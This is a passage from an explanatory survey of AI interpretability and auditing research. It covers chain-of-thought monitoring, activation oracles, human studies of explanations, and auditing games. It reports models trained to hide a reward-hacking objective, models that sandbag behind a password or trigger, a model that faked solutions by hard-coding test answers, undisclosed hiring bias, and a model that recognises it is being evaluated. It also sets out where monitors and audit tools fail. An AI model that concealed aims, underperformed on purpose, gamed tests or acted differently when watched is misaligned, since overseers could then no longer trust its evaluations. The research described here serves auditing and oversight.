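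Investigators may not need a complete account of a model's reasoning if the text contains enough to reveal what the model did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues were obvious, while others had to be deciphered, such as an email that defined the answer as the solution to a brainteaser plus 4. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

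METR's standard is looser than that of Chen and colleagues. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7. METR accepts this text because it includes the steps of the calculation, even though it is false about where the numbers came from.

METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, look for clue use without seeing the clues. It caught 99.3 per cent of cases and did almost as well with clues that required no written reasoning, but it raised a false alarm in 3.8 per cent of the runs that had no clue. If one run in a thousand involved misconduct, an auditor using this detector would get about 38 false alarms for every correct one. The task also made detection easier, because a copied answer to a hard mathematics problem looks quite different from a real solution, whereas plausible reasons for refusing a loan are much easier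 to write, whatever the real cause.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring chains of thought alongside other safety methods, but warn that the opportunity may be fragile. METR's results, which were strongest where the model needed to write down its reasoning, suggest one reason. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can also make the content of its chain of thought easier to control. OpenAI expects both trends to make this monitoring harder.

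The case against relying on a model's chain of thought is largely about the people who read it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought also treat them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so. A safety team can treat the text as a lead and run further tests, but a patient who reads a fluent diagnosis can't, and may rely on it more than the evidence warrants.

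### Automatic descriptions of internal features

Researchers can also have a second model describe the first one's internals, which avoids relying on the first model's own account. In the simplest version, a language model receives examples that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. Researchers can then have another model use the description to predict when the feature will be active, as Tigges and colleagues did with their descriptions of neurons. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) applies a similar test to features of image models. GPT-5.6-Terra receives an explanation of a feature and chooses which of two images activates the feature more, over 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and model.

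These tests measure whether a description predicts a feature's activity, so a description can pass without revealing anything about the feature's effects. Suppose the credit model had a second unit that always took the same value as h but had a weight of 0 in the score. "Active for residents of this neighbourhood" would fit both units equally well, but only h would lower anyone's score. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) describes a similar gap in research practice, where features are selected by how their activity varies with a behaviour and then used to change that behaviour, although the features that best track a behaviour may not be the best at changing it. An auditor given a list of labelled features therefore still has to intervene on them to learn their effects.

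### Models that put activations into words

Since at least 2024, researchers have trained models to describe the activations of another model, the internal values it computes as it processes a text. An activation oracle answers questions about these activations. Earlier work had used this approach only for narrow topics, and *Activation Oracles* (2025) extended it to questions of any kind. In the procedure described in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), researchers run the model being studied on a text, save some of its activations, rescale them, and insert them at placeholder positions in the oracle's input, followed by a question. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers.

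Activation oracles can invent answers to questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Rewording a question also shifted the oracles' scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models trained to use a secret word without revealing it, and found that further training an oracle on their activations could make it miss that concept in particular.

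Fraser-Taliente and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs neither questions nor known answers. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts. One turns an activation h into a text z, and the other tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average error

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the recovered activation. A text that omits important information makes recovery harder. The trained autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced this only slightly, so the two parts were probably not communicating in a hidden code.

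However, a text can be good enough for recovery and still contain false statements. The autoencoders made false claims about what the target model had read at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat through training. For example, when the model read a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder made a claim about a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several words were more often true. Nobody can check claims about what the model believes as directly as claims about what it read.

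Interventions can test these explanations indirectly. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the autoencoder's text suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in this text to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then tended to end the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but the intervention succeeded only about half the time. The edit might also have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely.

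A second experiment avoided that problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the autoencoder's text did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and applied the resulting difference to the model's activations, odd answers became more common than after a random change. This is good evidence that the autoencoder's text described an influence the model didn't mention, although the researchers note that the behaviour was sensitive to the exact prompt.

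These cases began with a description that looked interesting, but Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such descriptions generally help predict what a model will do. They started from odd behaviour in realistic conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, misleading parameter names caused Gemma-3-27B to misstate the range of a function called randomNum(max, min). It made the error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters a and b.

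A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It could read the conversation and consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, or automatically described sparse features. None of the three improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result held for two target models, and with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the cause was explicit in the autoencoder's text in 0.6 per cent of cases.

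In this test, the tools could only read activations, because a predictor that could intervene on them might have found the answer directly. The tools have done better at exposing behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model, so they may still be useful to auditors. Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they trained models to predict how an edit would change the models' own behaviour, and this ability carried over to new kinds of prompts. Training models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour gave weaker and mixed results. Anyone who can run the model can also do the experiment directly, and a complete investigation of one behaviour cost about 1 to 2 dollars.

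## Experiments with people who receive explanations

Most people who receive an explanation cannot run the model themselves. To find out what they gain from the explanation alone, researchers give volunteers a task with a known answer, such as judging whether a borrower repaid a loan, and advice from an AI system. One group sees only the advice, while another also sees an explanation. The researchers then compare how often each group decides correctly.

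An explanation can raise people's accuracy without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an explanation raises the rate at which people accept its answers by 10 percentage points, whether the answers are right or wrong. People then accept 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones, so their accuracy rises by 6 points although they are no better at telling when the system errs. If the system were right in only 50 cases, the gains and losses would cancel out. Careful studies therefore measure how often people accept correct advice separately from how often they accept wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance.

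### How much an explanation adds to advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people classified cases. The results are standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation of individual scores. People who received AI advice with an explanation outperformed people without any help by 0.52, and people who received only the advice by 0.09. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 0.09 difference would be less than one extra correct decision in a hundred.

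| Advice with an explanation, compared with advice alone | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies (7,706 participants) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

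Less reliable studies reported larger benefits. Without the high-risk studies, the estimate falls to 0.07 and is no longer clearly different from zero. The differences between types of explanation could be due to chance. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits its task matters more than its type. That would put counterfactuals at a disadvantage in these experiments, because participants had to classify a case rather than find a way to change its outcome.

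In some individual studies, one type of explanation helps more than others. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes research by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified people from tabular data or short biographies. Showing them similar cases improved their performance, but highlighting the important inputs did not. The pooled figures give little reason to expect the same result on other tasks.

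*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of explanations. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53, and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI explained itself. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding about explanations exploratory. It compares different experiments, which may also differ in their tasks and participants, whereas Haag compared groups within the same experiment. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

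*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested people on tasks where their accuracy was about the same as the AI's. Working with the AI improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes another experiment in which explanations helped no more than showing the model's confidence in its answer.

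*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests why results differ so much. It reanalyses two earlier experiments, one on detecting deceptive texts and one on judging whether a text was positive or negative. All three kinds of explanation improved decisions about deception. They barely helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what people already knew about the right answer. People can see that a review is hostile, but they may not know which words are typical of a fake one. Researchers could therefore test people without explanations first, to estimate the possible benefit before running a full study.

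### Reasons written by a language model

Language models usually give reasons without being asked, and the reasons read well even when the answer is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people still gave the wrong answer in 9 of them, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7.

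They then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people, who each answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional AI system. The system was wrong half the time, and its answers came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. People agreed less with wrong answers when the system linked to sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

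For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted participants who could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave them science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

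| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a chain of thought accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but practically the same share of wrong ones. This result does not support their conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. Only the one-sided argument raised both rates. Presenting both sides reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 7 percentage points, which looks promising, but each group made only about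 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

More persuasive wording does not seem to make people more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 320 people made predictions from census or student data. They saw the AI's prediction either alone or with one of three explanations that differed in how persuasively they were worded. The type of explanation accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in accuracy. People relied more on the AI when it gave a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than when it gave none, but this effect weakened when the wording was extremely persuasive.

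An explanation can also take the place of checking. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 non-experts to judge claims and an AI system's verdicts on them. Participants could open the underlying evidence. They relied on it in every condition, but opened it less often when they also received a written explanation, and went back to it when the explanation seemed inadequate. Similarly, a loan officer who reads a plausible explanation that an applicant missed two payments may not open the file and see that it shows only one.

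### Felt and tested understanding

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, distinguish functional understanding, which is enough to use something (knowing that a switch turns on a lamp), from structural understanding of how and why it works (knowing about electrical circuits). They recommend that researchers test the understanding people gain. Many studies instead ask participants how well they understood, and the answers can be misleading.

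In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them the same model's reasoning in six formats, with an error planted in some of the texts. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants found the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7 per cent of the correct texts. With the most popular format overall, in which the model first states a plan and then carries it out, they found the faulty step 57.1 per cent of the time and raised a false alarm on 19.2 per cent of the correct texts.

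Participants most often chose a third format, which splits the problem into smaller ones, as the best for locating errors. It did help them, with a success rate of 90.5 per cent, but it also had the highest rate of false alarms, 20.8 per cent. Each participant saw each format only once in this part of the study, so the differences in false alarms reflect the answers of only a few people. The plain and planned formats differ much more in how often participants found errors.

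The participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument did best, with 83 per cent of responses calling it helpful, although a different model had written it after the answer was given. The chain of thought, which the answering model had produced while reaching its answer, did worst, at 56.5 per cent. Participants' feeling of understanding was a poor guide to whether they had judged an answer well. When they found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they judged 66.7 per cent correctly.

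People can do well on tests of how well they understand a model and still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Those who could see a formula with only two inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see the formula's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who could not, apparently because they had more information to absorb. Later research has not settled how general this conflict is. Haag's pooled estimates exclude experiments in which people had to predict a model's output.

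### Judgements of fairness

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked people to guess occupations from short biographies. An AI system gave them recommendations and highlighted words as explanations. When it highlighted gendered words, people considered the system less fair and overrode more of the recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. When it highlighted words related to the job, people followed its recommendations more, including when it made stereotyped errors. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

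The explanations changed how fair the system seemed to people, which changed how they used it. Such explanations could protect people from discrimination by a model that openly uses a sensitive characteristic. They would probably fail with the neighbourhood detector, whose inputs look harmless, and might even make a loan officer more willing to follow the score.

### Clinicians, judges and data scientists

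Most of these participants were students or crowdworkers, who may not represent the professionals who use AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI help than other participants did, so experiments with crowdworkers might underestimate how much professionals gain from AI. However, this comparison was not specific to explanations.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. They gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0 per cent accurate. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps that marked the supposedly important parts of the chest X-ray. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by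 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The heat maps mostly did not help clinicians see that the model was relying on the wrong things.

Yacoby and colleagues (2022) asked eight sitting US state judges to think aloud as they considered a defendant's risk assessment along with counterfactuals, which stated how the assessment would differ if the defendant's circumstances were different. At first, the judges mistook these hypothetical changes for real ones. Once they understood the counterfactuals, they ignored them because they saw their job as deciding about the actual defendant, and none of their decisions changed. Eight judges are too few for a general conclusion, but their reason is a serious one, because counterfactuals are suited to showing people what they could change to get a different outcome, while a judge or a complaints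 officer has to decide about the person as they are.

Technical training doesn't eliminate over-reliance. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much and used the results to support conclusions that the methods could not justify.

### Mechanistic explanations for people outside the field

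Experiments that give mechanistic explanations to non-specialists are very rare. Researchers usually test their tools on people like themselves. For example, all 12 participants in the user study of *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring a language model's internal features, were computer science students who had previously taken part in research on language models. Lincroft and colleagues say that earlier studies had not addressed whether non-experts can use mechanistic explanations productively. Their own study is the closest to a controlled test of this question.

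PatchLens is a website that lets people intervene in a language model without writing code. It displays the words closest to the model's internal state for every word of a prompt and every layer of the model. Users can drag one of these states from one prompt onto another, which performs activation patching. If a user drags a state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower onto one about the Colosseum, the model may complete the second sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome".

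Before building the display, the researchers held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who used a more technical version of it. Nine of the ten who completed the workshop found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One student gave the model a list of male and female counterparts that ended with "pilot", and found that "steward" ranked highly in the middle layers, though the model's final answer was different. An auditor might want to know about this kind of hidden association, but the student did not know how to draw firm conclusions from it about the model in general. Several other students said they wanted a way to intervene.

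The main study had 61 participants without a background in AI. Thirty-two spent a session with PatchLens, and 29 spent one with Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built.

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Own rating of understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
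| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

The difference in test scores could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The two groups rated themselves about equally even though the PatchLens group scored lower, so self-ratings were again an unreliable guide to what people had learned. PatchLens users complained mainly about the controls, while the other group complained more about technical terms.

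The study shows that people with no training can carry out interventions on a model with 70 billion parameters and will use them to ask their own questions. It does not show whether they can interpret the results. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a patch with no effect is informative to a researcher but looks like a broken tool to a learner, and that a successful patch supports a conclusion about only one place in the model and one pair of prompts. The test also covered how language models work in general and did not require participants to explain a particular output, predict a new one or find an error.

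Knowing how a model works may not make people better at using it. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop people from following its wrong recommendations, and led them to ignore more of the correct ones. In research by Clerc and colleagues (2026), however, a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's responses.

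No one seems to have yet run the experiment most relevant to contesting decisions. For a range of refused applicants, it would show some people the counterfactual figure of 90,000, others the finding that a neighbourhood detector subtracted 3 points, and others both. It would then measure whether people could identify the applicants whom the lender refused only because of the detector. Without such a test, the argument that mechanistic findings would help people challenge decisions is based on what the findings contain, not on evidence that anyone outside the field can use them.

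### Short tasks and other people's decisions

In nearly all of these experiments, participants receive advice and make a decision about something else, which puts them in the position of a loan officer rather than an applicant. The experiments are also short, and participants have little to gain or lose. Palod and colleagues expected their study to take about 20 minutes and paid at most 5 dollars, and the median PatchLens participant took 54 minutes. A person who has been refused a mortgage might study an explanation for days, show it to a lawyer and distrust everything the lender says, or might be too upset or busy to read it. These experiments cannot show which reaction is more common, or whether a professional who sees the same kind of explanation every day learns from it or stops reading it.

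The error rates are also artificial. Kim et al. and Palod et al. made their systems wrong half the time to measure over-reliance with few questions. People have much less reason to stay alert when a system errs once in a hundred cases, so over-reliance could be worse in practice than in the laboratory.

Experiments that measure how accurately people decide also need a right answer to compare each decision with. A refused loan has no such answer, because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. A complaint that a lender's model penalises a neighbourhood can be justified even if the penalty makes the model's predictions more accurate, but a study that scores people on accuracy would count agreement with the model as success.

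The timing also differs. Haag included only experiments in which people saw the explanation while they were deciding, whereas a refused applicant receives one only after the lender has decided.

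## Auditing exercises with known faults

An auditor can usually run a model many times and sometimes examine its internals, but the findings are hard to score because nobody knows which faults the model has. If an auditor clears the lender's model, the model may be sound, or the auditor may have missed the neighbourhood detector. Researchers therefore train a model to have a particular fault or hidden aim, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault or aim is, and compare how often auditors with different tools and access find it.

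A fair exercise also needs models without the fault. Suppose researchers gave auditors 20 credit models with a neighbourhood detector and 20 without one. An auditor who flagged all 40 would be wrong about half of them, but would get a perfect score if the exercise included only the first 20.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Later exercises build on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

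One technique from that exercise, user persona sampling, has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned not to reveal something in its replies may still reveal it when writing as the user.

The result is good evidence that people can uncover an aim that a model has learned to hide. It is less useful for choosing between tools, because four teams and one model are too few to separate the contribution of internal features from that of questioning. Auditors who know the answer can't repeat the exercise, and it included no harmless models to test for false alarms.

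### Weak models and models that hold back

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models in its exercise. Sandbagging means performing below one's true ability in a test, and it could lead a developer to release a model whose dangerous abilities nobody had measured. One team prepared five language models, two of which sandbagged. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading the models' answers, prompting them and examining their internals, and then another 80 hours in which it could also train them.

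The sandbagging model Cedar imitated a much smaller model unless its input began with a secret password. It correctly counted 11 musical instruments in a list when given the password, but counted 8 without it, the kind of mistake the smaller model also made. A model called Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its software tools had the usual four-space indentation.

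The harmless models had oddities that could cause false alarms. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages. Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model that performed badly.

| Model | Sandbagged? | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, before they could train it | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
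| Oak | Yes, on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. They had relied mainly on reading answers and prompting, and the planted oddities made the harmless models look suspicious.

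Internal evidence would have helped somewhat. The auditors looked for deception using probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The probes flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tasks, but double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Training worked better than any other method. Training on a single correct example from a test brought a sandbagging model up to its full ability on that test, though the auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises. Some harmless models improved too, so an improvement does not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training as a way to remove sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. This gives a developer a more trustworthy test score but does not explain the model's behavior. Taylor and colleagues warn that models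 with a planted password may respond to such training more readily than models that hold back for other reasons, and that the study included too few models to estimate error rates.

### An automated auditor and 56 faulty models

An AI agent can repeat an audit as often as researchers like, because it starts each run with no memory of the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used such agents to compare tools on a much larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that display it or on documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The combinations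 produced 56 models.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated each faulty model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if another language model judged at least one of its ten guesses to be right.

| Added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion (the model continues raw text, outside the chat format), with a helper model | 58.0% |
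| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the auditor writes the start of the model's reply), with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Honesty steering (changing internal values to make answers more honest) | 22.3% |

The helper model generated many varied inputs and returned all the results to the agent. The helper made a large difference because agents used the tools badly on their own. For example, in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never tried it.

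None of the three most successful tools examines the model's internals. The five tools that do are activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which shows the words that an intermediate layer scores highest. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the average success rate was 46.9 per cent with an internal tool and 40.2 per cent with chat alone. Honesty steering lowered the internal tools' average because it led models to claim faults they did not have. The other four averaged about 51 per cent, still well below the 86.6 per cent that text completion with a helper reached on the same models.

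On models given the stronger training against confession, agents did slightly worse with internal tools than with chat alone. The hardest models to audit had this training and had learned their behaviour from conversations. No tool of any kind raised the success rate on them by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The tools had some clear successes that the averages don't show. One group of models was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one version of the test, agents that could only chat with the models discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led agents to ask about policy, and they succeeded in 8 runs. Activation oracles raised this to 14, and two of the tools that need no internal access raised it to 15.

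In other cases, the internal evidence was accurate but the agents did not work out what it meant. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems. Agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the faked solutions.

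These results are strong evidence that access to internals does not automatically improve an audit, but weaker evidence about what skilled auditors could do with that access. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the tools. In addition, three of the internal tools read the model's activity on 50 generic prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. But narrow training of this kind leaves unusually readable traces inside a model, so faults that arise by accident may be harder to find.

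The scoring is also generous, since a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. In a real audit of a lender, the nine wrong guesses would be false accusations, and the lender would probably not consider the audit a success.

### Bias in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, investigated a fault that nobody had planted. They gave language models real CVs under names that suggested different races and genders, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. The CVs were otherwise identical, so the names must have caused any systematic difference in interview rates.

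All the prompts told the models not to discriminate, and this worked in a simple version of the test. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, three commercial models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o) favoured black candidates over white ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, a model with public weights, rose from 2 to 11 points. The models also favoured women over men, though usually by less. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

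The bias was also hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before deciding removed the racial gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back. An auditor who ran only the simple test would have found no bias in any of the models.

The stated reasoning did not reveal the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no model justification that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks then looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet, with more extensive reasoning switched on, had changed its decision when the name changed. None of the reasoning acknowledged the candidate's race or gender.

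To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal values. At each layer, they averaged these values over texts that signalled one group and over texts that signalled another. After some rescaling, the difference between the averages gives a direction u, and the point halfway between them along that direction is b. They then replaced each set of internal values v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

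where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction. Every candidate ends up at the halfway point, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart. Karvonen and Marks made this change for race and gender at once.

In four models with public weights, the change reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and typically to less than 1. It lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It also worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned an alumni network at either a historically black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. The models had favoured candidates from the historically black colleges. The directions came from separate texts that did not concern these colleges, which supports the view that the models had inferred race from the college.

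Knowledge of the internals helped to repair the model here, not to discover the bias. A behavioural test exposed the bias, and another confirmed that the change had reduced it. Finding the directions requires labelled examples, here of race and gender, just as training a linear classifier does.

The repair also requires choosing one value for everyone, which isn't obvious from the formula. In the credit model, the same method would set h to 0.5, so all applicants with one missed payment would need an income of 75,000, instead of 90,000 for residents of the neighbourhood and 60,000 for everyone else. This treats the two groups equally, but a lender that wanted to abolish the penalty would set h to 0. Karvonen and Marks used the halfway point partly because setting the position to zero badly damaged some of their models.

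### Audits that need no explanation

Some audits measure only a model's outcomes, without examining its reasons or internals. New York City's Local Law 144, which was enacted in December 2021 and took effect in July 2023, requires such audits for automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. According to *NYC Local Law 144*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, employers must also make public disclosures and notify the candidates and employees affected. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

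The audits measure disparate impact, which is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rate for women is 60 per cent of the rate for men. An auditor needs only a record of who applied, which group they belonged to and who was selected.

One advantage of comparing selection rates is that nobody has to decide whether an explanation is faithful, and an employer can't rebut the figures with a plausible story about how the tool works. A gap can appear whether the tool used a person's race directly or inferred it from their college. Running a model on new inputs has similar advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the results of such tests are sure to be faithful to the system's behaviour, and that the method is the same whatever the system's internal design.

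But outcome audits find only gaps between the groups they compare. *Null Compliance* notes that audits under Local Law 144 cover only race and gender, so a penalty on older or disabled applicants could go unnoticed. Even a fault that mostly harms a group the audit covers may change that group's overall approval rate too little to be noticed. Suppose that 6 per cent of one ethnic group's loan applicants live in the detector's neighbourhood, compared with 1 per cent of another's, and that the detector turns an approval into a refusal for a quarter of these residents. If both groups would otherwise have an approval rate of 60 per cent, the detector lowers the rates to 58.5 and 59.75 per cent. The first rate is still 98 per cent of the second, so few auditors would investigate.

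Selection rates also depend on both the tool's behaviour and differences between applicants. If one group's applicants had less experience on average, a bias in that group's favour could bring the two rates closer together and make the tool appear fairer in the audit. Karvonen and Marks avoided this problem by changing only the name on each CV, but that requires being able to run the model. When an outcome audit does find a gap, it does not show which part of the system caused it or which applicants would otherwise have been selected.

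A legal duty to audit also depends on enforcement. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller concluded that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance and problems with how the city handled complaints.

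### Models that recognise tests

Every behavioural audit relies on the assumption that a model treats the auditor's cases like any others. This is safe for the credit model, which computes the same formula for everyone, but less safe for a language model, which may pick up signs that it is being tested. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The technical report behind this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

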